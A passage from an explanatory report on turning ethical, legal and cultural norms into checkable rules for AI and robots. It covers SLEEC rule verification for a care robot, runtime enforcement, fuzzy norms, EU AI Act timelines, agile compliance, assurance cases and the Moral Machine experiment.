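Researchers have built two kinds of tool to search for these faults. The York group's tool SLEECVAL uses process algebra, which describes a system mathematically as a set of possible sequences of events. It translates rules into tock-CSP, a process algebra in which a "tock" event marks the passing of one unit of time. A model checker, a program that explores all the sequences a description allows, then compares the rules in pairs to find conflicts and redundancies.

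Comparing rules in pairs can miss a conflict among three. Suppose a robot must call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm, must ask the user before it calls anyone, and must not speak while she is asleep. If the alarm goes off while she is asleep and she doesn't wake up, the robot can obey any two of these rules but not all three.

LEGOS-SLEEC, developed mainly at the University of Toronto, checks all the rules together. It translates them into first-order logic, which can express times, quantities and yes-or-no conditions, and passes them to a satisfiability checker that works on the same principle as a SAT solver. If the checker proves that no behaviour satisfies all the rules, the tool uses the proof to highlight the clauses responsible. If the rules miss a case, it shows a sequence of events in which the harm occurs although the robot obeys every rule.

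Feng and colleagues tried this approach in nine case studies, including care robots, factory robots and drones that look for diseased trees. Ethicists, lawyers, psychologists, engineers and others wrote 233 rules, and the tool helped them find 62 problems. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025), which describes the improved tool, also reports 233 rules but only 40 problems, and does not explain the difference. Both counts amount to about one problem for every four to six rules, so even experienced professionals need help with the logic. The case studies did not measure whether the corrected rules made the robots behave better.

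Users of the first version could be left guessing what was wrong when they misspelt an event, and its reports listed every measure at every moment, even though the case studies had 25 measures on average. Kolyakov and colleagues shortened the reports and tested the new version with a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer. All four solved problems faster. The psychologist resolved a conflict in less than half the earlier time, while the doctor, who was already quick, took about a quarter less time. But each person worked on different cases with the two versions, and the new one also completes words automatically, so the test doesn't show how much the shorter reports helped.

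### A fall, a refusal and a smoke alarm

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) show what a conflict looks like in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*. Their example is ALMI, a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Its developers chose its tasks together with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. It fetches ingredients and gives reminders while the user cooks pasta, and it calls for help in an emergency. With plainer names for the events, two of its rules are:

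```
Smoke rule: when SmokeAlarm then CallForHelp within 2 minutes

Fall rule:  when PersonOnFloor then CallForHelp within 4 minutes
              unless userDoesNotAgree then
              do not CallForHelp within 4 minutes
```

The exception in the fall rule protects a user who has slipped and doesn't want an ambulance. Suppose she falls at 12:00 and refuses help, so the robot may not call before 12:04. At 12:01 the smoke alarm goes off, and the smoke rule requires a call by 12:03. The robot will break one of the rules whatever it does. Someone who read the rules separately could easily miss this conflict, because it arises only if the alarm follows soon after the fall.

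Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, so that the robot can call between 12:01 and 12:03 and obey both rules. This removes the conflict but changes the moral content of the fall rule, because a fully conscious user's refusal of help is now respected for only one minute, even when there is no fire. The robot may also still have to break a rule if it delays. If the alarm goes off 90 seconds before the fall and the robot has not called by the time she falls, its deadline expires 30 seconds into the ban.

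It would probably be better to keep the longer ban and add fire as another exception. Calinescu and colleagues let a smoke alarm override the ban when they describe how ALMI would apply the rules, but the written rules don't include this priority. A tool that checks only the written rules would therefore check something different from what the robot does.

The original fall rule is also too restrictive. An unconscious person can't agree, so the robot would have to treat her as having refused. Calinescu and colleagues fix this by applying the ban only if she is responsive and does not agree. The robot then has to find out whether she is responsive, for instance by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply, so the rule depends on how well it recognizes one. If it mistook a voice on the television for an answer, it might conclude that an unconscious woman had refused help. It would then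 have to wait a minute before it was allowed to call, and even then the rule would not require it to.

### From checked rules to a working robot

Calinescu and colleagues propose a five-stage process for AI agents. Developers list what the agent can sense and do, write the rules with the people concerned, check the rules, build them into the agent, and verify that the agent complies. If a stage fails and returning to an earlier one does not help, they cancel the project. Calinescu and colleagues count this as a good outcome because it prevents a harmful product. EDAP's tables, by contrast, contain no instruction to abandon a project. Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the stages with ALMI but report no trial of the whole process.

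To build the rules in, developers include examples of compliance and violation in the agent's training data, such as falls where the user does or doesn't agree to a call. They also add "guardrails", separate software that monitors what the agent perceives and decides, and blocks actions the rules forbid. Guardrails are more useful when the norms change, because developers can update them without retraining the whole agent.

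Verification compares the rules with a description of the agent. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) explains that formal verification uses mathematical techniques to establish whether a formal description of a system satisfies a logical specification. For ALMI, the description is a diagram in the RoboChart language, which software can translate into tock-CSP.

Calinescu and colleagues imagine that ALMI's engineers have mistakenly let the robot finish what it is doing before it responds to an emergency. The verification tool produces a counterexample, a sequence of events that breaks a rule. In it, the robot is fetching ingredients when the user falls. Three minutes pass before it abandons the ingredients, and two more before it has her consent and calls for help, a total of five minutes when the fall rule allows four. A counterexample is more useful to engineers than a bare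 "failed" because it shows them which steps caused the delay.

When the tool finds no counterexample, it has proved that the robot, as described, obeys the rules in every situation the description covers. Together with the check for conflicts, this proof gives developers strong evidence they can't get from ordinary testing, since testers can try only some of the possible sequences. Developers can also use this evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system meets a standard.

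The proof does not cover errors by the robot's sensors. Suppose the dressing robot's camera mistakes an undressed user for a dressed one 2 percent of the time. The robot could follow the curtain rule perfectly and still expose her in two of every hundred such requests. The physical robot may also differ from its description in other ways, although developers can reduce this risk by generating its code from the verified diagram.

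The proof also does not show that the rules are good. A robot that always refused to open the curtains could pass a check against a rule that told it to refuse. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) points out that what seems obviously reasonable to people in a given situation is very hard to write down as requirements. For example, ALMI's mealtime rule requires the robot to tell the user within ten minutes that it is time to eat, unless she is busy, in which case it reminds her later. The rule sets no limit on "later", so a user with memory problems who spent the afternoon on a jigsaw puzzle might miss lunch without the robot breaking any rule.

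### Enforcing the rules while the robot runs

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that applies SLEEC rules while a robot is working. One part monitors the robot's surroundings, a second uses the rules to work out the robot's duties, and a third turns these duties into tasks that take priority over the robot's other plans. The robot's makers can otherwise choose how it plans and learns.

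Their example is a robot in a rehabilitation centre that helps patients with diabetes exercise and keep to a diet. One of its nine rules covers a patient who asks for food outside mealtimes. The robot explains why the patient has to wait, unless the patient's blood sugar is low, in which case it gives them a suitable snack and informs a nurse.

De Sanctis and colleagues ran 750 tests with randomly chosen conditions, and the program selected the correct duty every time. It took 76 milliseconds on average and never more than 104. The rules accounted for less than 2 milliseconds, and passing messages and preparing data took most of the rest. This delay would hardly matter for a robot that reminds people to eat.

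Evaluation time grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so a rule set twice as large takes about four times as long. De Sanctis and colleagues tested artificial sets of up to 1,200 clauses. The largest real set they considered had 39 rules, and evaluating a set of about that size took about 15 milliseconds. Speed is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for care robots.

The perfect score shows that the program applies the rules as its authors intended, because they worked out the expected answers from the same rules. The tests also supplied simulated conditions and did not rely on the robot's own sensors. Whether the intended behaviour is right is a separate matter, and one of the exercise rules shows how far the two can diverge. When a patient is not exercising, the robot waits a minute and then shows the next exercise. The rule has three exceptions, in this order:

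1. If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages the patient.
2. If it has already done so, it asks on its screen how the patient would like to continue.
3. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

De Sanctis and colleagues follow Troquard and colleagues in counting a later exception only if all the earlier ones apply too. If a patient completes every repetition and then feels a sharp pain in the knee, the first exception, for doing too few repetitions, doesn't apply. The robot therefore never gets to the third exception, and after a minute it shows the next exercise. In the version of the language that Calinescu and colleagues use, the last exception that holds decides the response regardless of the earlier ones, so the same rule would alert the nurse. The curtain rule gives the same result on both readings, which may be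 why the difference is easy to overlook.

De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order so that the robot would not interrupt a session for someone who merely lacked motivation. They add that the robot's ordinary program should deal with severe physical problems. This division of work is reasonable, but a nurse reading the rule would probably assume it covered the knee. People who approve such rules should see a table of cases like the one for the curtains as well as the text.

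The researchers also showed that a real humanoid robot, ARI, could carry out the exercise rule. This prototype does not yet handle time limits, so it could not follow a rule like ALMI's, which depends on calling within two or four minutes.

### Rules for matters of degree

The curtain rule treats "dressed" and "highly distressed" as either true or false, but a user may be only partly dressed. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) propose using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 (false) and 1 (true). They also replace "unless" with a chain of "if … then … else", which they consider less ambiguous. This replacement doesn't change the decisions about the curtains.

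The user gives each kind of clothing a value and sets a threshold for being dressed. In one example, tops count as 0.4, trousers or skirts as 0.5 and dresses as 1, and the threshold is 0.8. A T-shirt and trousers add up to 0.9, so the robot treats the user as dressed. One sock and a hat come to only 0.23. The numbers can also reflect a user's culture. A woman who doesn't consider herself dressed without a headscarf could give her dress 0.7 and her headscarf 0.3, and set the threshold at 1.

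The robot estimates the user's distress from their age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. It calculates how far each reading counts as low, medium or high, then applies rules such as "if the user is old and all three readings are high, distress is high". Several rules can partly apply at once, so the robot averages their results, weighting each by how well the rule fits. Low distress counts as 0.2, medium as 0.5 and high as 0.8. In the worked example, the result is 0.635, which exceeds the threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains even though the user is undressed.

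The calculation is less objective than it looks. If only the "medium" and "high" rules apply, a result of 0.635 means that 55 percent of the weight is on medium distress and 45 percent on high. Assadi and Inverardi nevertheless classify it as high, because they judge that the "high" region dominates above 0.6. With a threshold of 0.65, the robot would have kept the curtains closed. Fuzzy logic replaces the moral decision about what "highly" means with one about where to set the threshold, and somebody still has to justify that choice.

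The readings may also be poor evidence of distress. A fever or a walk upstairs can raise a person's heart rate, and someone in despair may have normal blood pressure. Assadi and Inverardi work through the example on paper without testing it on a robot or people. A useful test would compare the robot's scores with the judgements of carers who know the users well. The simpler fuzzy rule for clothing seems more promising, because users can set the values themselves and tell at once when the robot makes a mistake.

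### Revising the rules

People who write SLEEC rules expect to revise them many times. Townsend and colleagues question a rule again whenever they add an exception to it. Calinescu and colleagues propose a process in which a failed check can lead developers to change the rules or the machine itself, as when ALMI needed a way to tell whether a user was responsive.

De Sanctis and colleagues revised the rehabilitation robot's rules after interviews with four experts. The rule for starting a training session originally had an exception for physical discomfort. In response to the experts' comments, the researchers changed it to an exception about privacy in a warm room. If the patient wants the door closed but the room is too hot, the robot asks for permission to leave it open. Under two further rules, the session starts if the patient agrees; otherwise, the robot closes the door and alerts a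 nurse. All four experts were computing researchers who had published on SLEEC rules, so they were well placed to notice an unclear exception. The interviews did not include patients or nurses, who might have raised practical questions, such as why the room had no fan.

The experts also disagreed about why the robot should not share a patient's data without consent. Two thought it was to respect the patient's autonomy, while another saw it as a legal requirement. De Sanctis and colleagues adopted the legal view. The robot behaves the same either way, but the reason matters when somebody wants to change the rule. A team may adjust a rule that serves a patient's preferences if the patient asks, but it can't set aside a legal requirement that way.

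Developers can load new rules into De Sanctis and colleagues' program while the robot is running, without changing the robot's own software. This would help when a patient has unusual wishes or moves to another ward. But each change can introduce a new conflict, so developers should recheck the whole set of rules before loading it. According to Calinescu and colleagues, nobody has yet solved the problem of how an agent could adapt to a new user's norms by itself and keep the guarantees from the original checks.

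None of these researchers connects the revisions to Scrum, but the two would fit together quite well. A team could store the rules with its code and run the checks after every change, as it does with other automated tests. It could draw new rules from moral stories and new exceptions from complaints at the sprint review. The team should also keep the record of which principles each exception serves. Otherwise, a developer who found the instruction to open the curtains on an undressed user might think it was a mistake and delete it.

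## Showing outsiders that legal, moral and cultural standards are met

A robot that obeys its written rules still has to satisfy people who did not help write them. An inspector may ask whether it complies with the law, a patient's daughter may ask whether anyone should have built it, and care home residents may ask whether it fits the way they live. The Munich group's definition of an ethical machine covers all three questions by requiring the machine to meet legal, moral and cultural standards. But different people judge each standard, and evidence that satisfies the inspector may not persuade the daughter.

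### Which duties under the EU AI Act apply now

Outsiders can check legal standards most easily, because the text is public and authorities and courts can apply it. For AI products in Europe, the most detailed text is the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and regulates systems according to the risk they pose. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including emotion recognition in workplaces. Its examples of high-risk uses include software that sorts job applications, marks exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Companies that develop high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible.

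Most of these high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June in *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reported in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), nine days before the old deadline. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates:

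| Date | Duties | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight of the nine bans; AI literacy | Apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models | Apply |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | Apply |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child abuse material; marking of synthetic content by certain older systems | Apply |
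| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment | Postponed from August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate | Postponed from August 2027 |

For most uses in Annex III, the company will assess whether its own system complies, and national authorities can check afterwards. A company can strengthen its position by following a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has listed the standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system conforming to it meets the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and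 the others are still in development. For now, a company's claim that its recruitment software meets the high-risk requirements rests mostly on its own assessment.

### From an article of the Act to a backlog item

The Act prescribes results, but it doesn't specify in which meeting or document a team should do the work. Schrader, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development*, wrote a guideline to fill this gap. They rated all 113 articles for how much each one affects a team's technology, legal obligations and organisation. They then compared the most relevant articles with known problems in agile teams that use AI, such as unclear responsibility, and condensed the result into twelve items in five groups:

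| Group | What the team should do | Where it can do this |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Assign responsibility for AI explicitly; document who has it | Working agreement (the team's own rules), definition of done |
| Risk and quality | Check data quality continuously; identify and assess AI risks repeatedly; review AI output under human oversight | Definition of done, backlog refinement, sprint review, retrospective |
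| Transparency | Make AI's influence on the work traceable; discuss it in regular meetings | Definition of done, decision log, sprint review |
| Monitoring | Reflect on changes in the law; verify and document compliance continuously | Retrospective, definition of done |
| Sandboxes | Run AI systems in a sandbox before real use; discuss the results; document the use | Sandbox protocol, sprint review, retrospective, decision log |

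Eleven practitioners, from fields such as car making, insurance and public administration, rated each item from 1 to 5 for how understandable, relevant and feasible it was, then gave interviews of about half an hour. The median rating was 4 in most cases. Reviewing AI output under human oversight scored highest, with a median of 5 on all three criteria. Tracing AI's influence on the work scored 3 for feasibility and received the survey's only "strongly disagree". Reflecting on legal changes in the retrospective scored 3 for both relevance and feasibility, and one participant thought such matters needed coordination across the whole organisation.

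Participants also rejected leaving compliance to the product owner, the scrum master or a compliance officer alone. They wanted to cover it in their existing meetings, because teams under pressure tend to drop separate compliance meetings first.

These are the opinions of eleven people, mostly coaches, managers and consultants, whom the researchers found largely through their own contacts. The study measured how feasible the items seemed to them but did not follow a team using the guideline on a project. No legal expert formally checked whether the items accurately reflect the articles they are based on, and Schrader and colleagues advise companies to arrange such a check before adopting the guideline.

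The guideline's most popular item, human oversight, shows why the legal check matters. Article 14 of the Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, and override or stop it. For software that ranks job applications, this means the recruiters who use it. The development team could check 50 rankings at every sprint review and consider the item done, but still not meet the requirement, because those checks don't help recruiters oversee the software.

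The team would need a backlog item such as "As a recruiter, I want to see why an application ranks low and move it up, so that we don't lose a good candidate." Its acceptance criteria might be:

- The screen shows the main reasons for each ranking.
- The recruiter can change any ranking, and the system records the change.
- The system sends no rejection until a person has opened the application.

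Ordinary software tests can confirm that all this works, but they can't show that the oversight is effective. To test that, the team could give 20 recruiters 50 applications each, including ten good ones that the software has ranked far too low. If the recruiters pick out nine of the ten on average, the company has strong evidence to show an inspector. If they pick out only three, the recruiters are mostly accepting whatever the software suggests, even though it still meets every acceptance criterion. The team should keep the trial's design and results, the version it tested and a note of what it changed afterwards, because a line in the sprint review's minutes saying that it "discussed human oversight" would be very weak evidence.

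The guideline may also lead teams to do more than the law requires. Two participants distinguished between developing AI and developing *with* AI. Using a coding assistant to write an ordinary payroll program doesn't make a team the provider of a high-risk system, so the Act's documentation duties for such systems don't require the team to trace the assistant's influence on every file. The sandbox items are another example, because the Act's regulatory sandboxes are supervised schemes that companies may join voluntarily. Member states have until August 2027 to get one running, so a team that took these items literally might not have a sandbox to join yet.

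Schrader and colleagues recommend revising the guideline regularly, for example every quarter. Their August 2026 paper shows why, as it still gives 2 August 2026 as the date for the high-risk duties.

### When people work around the policy

Some of the same researchers had already found that a company's written policy can be a poor guide to what its staff do. For *Between Policy and Practice*, Neumann, Bischof and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people between March and May 2025 in three German organisations: a software site of a large car manufacturer, a software company with about 150 employees, and a consultancy with eight.

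The car manufacturer had not approved ChatGPT, but developers used it under an informal understanding that this was in their "private time". The software company had much more detailed rules. It sorted AI tools by the AI Act's risk levels, kept a list of approved tools and had an expert group examine new ones. ChatGPT was not approved there either, but it was the tool people used most.

The software company also required two authorised people to review any AI-generated content and approve it by email before anyone used it. Neumann and colleagues consider this rule unworkable, and a rough calculation suggests why. If six developers each accept 20 suggestions a day, two reviews per suggestion make 240 reviews, which take twelve hours at three minutes each. In the policy, the company also promised at least two training sessions a year, but interviewees either had not heard of them or said the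 sessions only explained the policy.

The consultancy paid for ChatGPT but had hardly any rules for its use. It left most decisions to its staff, who relied on their own judgement and wanted clearer, legally sound guidance. Some used private accounts for sensitive topics to keep the data separate.

Neumann and colleagues conclude that a ban without a practical alternative leads to hidden use of AI and may increase the risk. The car manufacturer, for example, had an agreement that the supplier of its approved coding assistant would not train models on its data. A developer who pasted the same code into a private ChatGPT account would lose that protection. Three organisations are too few to tell how common this is, but the cases show how documents could mislead an outsider. An inspector who read only the documents would probably have rated the software company best of the three.

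The company could replace its rule with one that people can follow, such as requiring a second reviewer only for changes that affect personal data or encryption. The inspector could then pick 30 such changes at random and ask to see the reviews.

### Data protection and product liability

Data protection law applies to software whether or not it uses AI. Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data to build protection into the processing from the planning stage onwards. This protection must be appropriate, given the available technology, the cost and the risks to people. By default, the organisation may process only the data it needs for each purpose, which also limits how long it keeps them and who can see them.

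For the recruitment software, the team might set the system to delete applications after six months unless the applicant agrees to a longer period. The evidence would be the default setting in the released version, a test showing that old applications are deleted, and a record of why the team chose six months. The duty falls on the employer who uses the software, not directly on the company that wrote it, though the employer will probably pass it on in the contract. National data protection authorities judge whether the measures are "appropriate", which requires weighing cost against risk, so a record of the team's deliberation has a direct legal use.

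The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies after a product has harmed somebody. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. The damage can include medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of private data. People can't claim compensation under the directive for discrimination alone, so a job applicant rejected because of discrimination would have to rely on other laws.

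Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, they presume that the product was defective. They also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. This gives companies a reason to keep records, but the records can also be used against them. If a care robot's risk log shows that the team knew the robot could trap a patient's hand and postponed the repair three times, an injured patient's lawyer can use the log as evidence. A careful record of deliberation is no defence in itself, because the court judges how safe the product was, not how conscientious the team was.

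### Building a small ethics assurance case

No authority decides whether a product as a whole is morally acceptable. Safety engineers face a similar problem, since no single test can establish that an oil platform or an aircraft is safe. After the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, a public inquiry led the British offshore industry to adopt safety cases. A safety case is an argument, based on evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. It is the best-known kind of assurance case.

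*Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) extends the method to principles such as fairness and accountability. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) provides a detailed template. The template's main claim is that using a system is ethically acceptable, which the paper takes to mean that the people affected "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it". Four claims support it: the system benefits people, doesn't cause unjustified harm, doesn't unduly restrict anyone's autonomy, and distributes its benefits and burdens fairly.

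Porter and colleagues illustrate the template with driverless taxis that carry passengers from a city's main railway station. Suppose the operator wrote a small case for this service after a trial, and then asked critics to add whatever counted against it. With invented figures, the case might look like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People benefit | Passengers wait less | The average wait fell from 12 minutes to 5 | Wheelchair users waited 35 minutes, because only 2 of the 50 cars had ramps |
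| Nobody suffers unjustified harm | The cars injure fewer people than human drivers do | No serious injuries in 300,000 km | The distance is too short to support the argument |
| People keep their autonomy | Passengers can stop the car at any time | All 40 test passengers stopped it within five seconds | Pedestrians cannot opt out of the cameras |
| Benefits and burdens are fair | Taxi drivers who lose work receive retraining | The operator has signed an agreement with the drivers' union | The agreement excludes self-employed drivers |

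The safety evidence is probably the weakest, although it looks the strongest. If nobody has suffered a serious injury in *n* kilometres, we can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. For 300,000 km, that limit is one serious injury per 100,000 km. If human drivers in this city cause one per 2 million km, the driverless taxis could be five times as dangerous and still have had an almost even chance of causing none over that distance. The operator would need about 6 million km without a serious injury to show that the taxis are no worse than human drivers. Until then, it should make a weaker claim or add other evidence, such as the number of minor collisions and emergency stops.

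Under the template, no group may bear only risks, and a group that bears risks for very little benefit must receive more benefit or compensation. The self-employed taxi drivers stand to lose their income and gain nothing, so the operator has to include them in the retraining or offer them something else. If the operator can't correct this imbalance, Porter and colleagues assume that starting the service would not be ethically acceptable. They also ask whether a system entrenches existing inequalities. The shortage of ramps would do this, because people who already have trouble getting around the city would fall further behind everyone else.

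What remains goes to a meeting of specialists and representatives of the people affected. They move back and forth between their intuitions about the case, ethical principles, and technical and financial facts, and adjust the plan until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. Porter and colleagues take this procedure from the philosopher John Rawls, who called its result reflective equilibrium. They recommend including an independent person, such as an ethicist, so that the richest participants don't dominate.

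A lot depends on the word "reasonably". A taxi company might reject the service because it would lose profits, and a resident because she dislikes having cameras outside her house. Somebody has to decide which of these objections is reasonable, and two panels could decide differently. Porter and colleagues admit that nobody has settled how to measure harms such as anxiety or loss of privacy, or how much of them is tolerable. Their driverless taxi example is hypothetical, and they left real cases to later research. A shorter list of affected people makes the test easier to pass, and they ask how far the list should extend. It might include the workers who label images for the cars' software, or future generations.

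If the case passes, an outsider learns that particular people examined particular evidence about one use of the system and found no decisive objection. The conclusion doesn't apply to night-time journeys or to the next town. New evidence can also overturn it, so the operator has to keep collecting evidence after launch.

Burr and Leslie put more weight on how a team builds the case. They object to audits and similar checks done after the important decisions have been made, and they want people to reflect at every stage of a project. Writing the case early lets a team find gaps in the evidence while it can still fill them. This would suit Scrum quite well, since the operator's developers could spend a sprint on the claim with the weakest support. If they had written rules for the car's behaviour and formally verified them, they could include the proof as evidence.

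### Can a well-documented decision be wrong?

An assurance case and a record in the style of the EDAP scheme are useful together, because the assurance case justifies the option the company chose, while the record also shows which options the team rejected and why. Suppose the operator's record shows that the team considered blurring faces inside the car, before any images left it, but rejected the idea because it would cost 900 euros per vehicle. A resident who objects to the cameras might never have learned about this option from the assurance case alone. With the record, she can argue that 900 euros per vehicle is a small price for her privacy.

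Documents can also create false confidence. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but in his official review of 2009, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that it was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. This was partly because the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe after 30 years of flying, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that belief.

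A decision can be wrong even when its record is honest and accurate. The taxi operator might write that a ramp costs 8,000 euros, that wheelchair users make only 1 percent of taxi journeys, and that two ramps for 50 cars are therefore enough. This reasoning is easy to follow, but it judges people's needs by how often they travel now, and wheelchair users may take few taxis because they have learned that suitable ones rarely come. Even if the figure were a fair measure of demand, it wouldn't justify making wheelchair users wait seven times as long as other passengers.

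Zuber and colleagues ask for transparent reasons, which let someone else find a mistake of this kind, but their scheme gives that person no power to reopen the decision. A company that wants outsiders to trust its record could let them write the counter-evidence themselves and commit to answering every entry.

### What the Moral Machine measured

Cultural standards are harder to identify than laws because no parliament adopts them and neighbours may disagree about them. One approach is to ask as many people as possible, as Edmond Awad and colleagues did on a very large scale in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018). Visitors to their website saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups should die. The groups differed in up to nine respects, such as the number of people, their age, sex and social status, and whether they were crossing legally.

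The researchers collected almost 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. Overall, people had strong preferences for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The researchers then grouped 130 countries by how similar their answers were and found three clusters:

- a Western cluster, with North America and much of Europe
- an Eastern cluster, with countries such as Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia
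- a Southern cluster, with most of Latin America and some countries with French influence

The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People in the Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

This is good evidence that moral intuitions vary between regions, but treating the results as instructions for building cars would be a mistake. Participants chose to visit the website and were more often young, male and educated than the general population. The dilemmas were also artificial, since a real car can rarely identify a pedestrian's age or profession, and brakes seldom fail in front of exactly two groups of people. Engineers more often have to decide how much room a car should leave a cyclist when this means driving closer to oncoming traffic.

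The form of the question probably affected the answers too, because participants had to choose one group or the other. In a 2020 study in *Nature*, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray also let people choose to treat both groups equally, and most preferred the car to ignore sex, age and social status. Many of the preferences in the original experiment may therefore have been tie-breakers that people would not have wanted as rules.

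Even a perfect survey would not settle whether it is right to act on what most people prefer. Participants in the Moral Machine markedly preferred sparing people of high social status, such as executives, over homeless people. If 90 percent of a country shared that preference, a car that acted on it would still treat a homeless person's life as worth less. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age or sex when an accident is unavoidable. Awad and colleagues themselves wrote that policymakers should not necessarily follow public opinion on such points.

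Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, nevertheless built a prototype in 2018 that learned from the choices of 1.3 million participants and picked the option that voters like them would prefer. The philosopher Hubert Etienne objected in 2021 that adding up individual reactions to dilemmas doesn't make the result ethical. The people who are outvoted may also be the ones who would be hit, which is the weakness the Munich group feared in its argument about dissent.

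### What affected groups and local reviewers can establish

A company can learn more about cultural standards from the people who will live with its product than from a global average. Porter and colleagues imagine a passenger travelling alone at night who doesn't want the taxi to pick up a drunken stag party. Suppose the operator surveys 1,000 passengers about sharing rides for a lower fare, and 880 are in favour. The 120 who object include 100 of the 150 passengers who regularly travel alone at night, so two-thirds of the people with most to fear are against a plan that 88 percent support. Talking to them would probably lead to a simple solution, such as letting passengers refuse company after 10 p.m. without paying more.

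Burr and Leslie consider participation necessary for an assurance case to have moral legitimacy. They hope it will also help prevent "ethics washing", in which a company uses ethics mainly for publicity. But a company can use participation for publicity too, for instance by inviting residents to comment after it has bought the cars. The best evidence of a serious consultation is a list of the objections, with the change each one led to or the reason for rejecting it. An outsider should be suspicious if 60 residents raised 25 objections and the design did not change.

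Local reviewers can learn whether people understand the product, which features they find useful or humiliating, and on what conditions they would accept it. They can also notice things that visiting engineers would miss, such as a market that fills the station square every Thursday. In the example by Porter and colleagues, residents might agree to the taxis on condition that the council publishes air-quality data and reconsiders the service if pollution exceeds an agreed limit. Such conditions are useful because people can later check whether the operator and the council have kept to them.

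The reviewers cannot consent on behalf of everyone who crosses the square, or waive other people's rights. Porter and colleagues suggest that a trustworthy regulator could consent for people where it isn't feasible to ask each of them. A panel of older men might sincerely report that nobody in the district minds cameras, so it matters who chose the panel and who is missing from it. The reviewers' verdict also becomes outdated as residents move, habits change and the operator updates the software. If the company claims that a product suits a place, it should name the place, the date and the groups it consulted.

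### Where the three standards come apart

A product can be lawful and still morally wrong. Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that human oversight be possible, doesn't apply to recruitment software until December 2027. Until then, a company can sell software that ranks people in ways no recruiter can understand without violating that article, although data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply. The EU postponed the deadline mainly because standards and authorities weren't ready, and the delay doesn't reduce the harm to a good applicant whom the software wrongly ranks last. A development team therefore can't answer a moral objection by pointing to the new date. It can build in now the oversight that the law will require from December 2027.

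In the opposite case, a choice seems right but breaks the law. Suppose a passenger has a heart attack in a driverless taxi five kilometres from the hospital, at night, on empty streets with a limit of 30 km/h. The journey takes ten minutes at that speed but would take six at 50 km/h. A court might well excuse a human driver who sped. The taxi's developers, however, would have to write the offence into the software in advance, for thousands of cars and for emergencies that the system might misjudge. They should probably keep the car within the limit, have it call an ambulance to meet it on the way, and ask the authorities for an exemption with clear conditions. The record should state that the team considered the limit too strict for this case, so that the authorities can see what harm the rule may do.

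Some features are acceptable in one place but not in another. Passengers in one city might welcome a camera inside the taxi because it makes them feel safe, while passengers in another might see it as surveillance. The operator can leave the camera on in the first city and off in the second, as long as both settings are legal. This works because the passengers are mostly deciding about their own comfort and privacy. But if residents of one district asked the taxis not to pick up people from a nearby Roma settlement, the operator should refuse. Even if every resident agreed, the people being refused rides would not have.

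## Whether teams have the time and power to act on ethical concerns

A development team may know what its product should do and still be unable to build it, because somebody else controls the budget and the release date. The Munich group concluded that developers' good will is not enough. In his interview with bidt, Gogoll said that ethical development should not be "the heroic feat of individuals". He said developers need incentives to raise ethical questions, which are hard to pursue in a company focused only on efficiency and getting to market quickly.

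EDAP and similar procedures depend on at least four conditions. A team needs time to discuss a problem and fix it, and someone has to be responsible for making sure both happen. People must be able to object without risking their jobs, and managers have to support decisions that cost money. Interviews and surveys suggest that many companies don't meet these conditions, though the situation looks worse in some studies than in others.

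### What engineers do about their concerns

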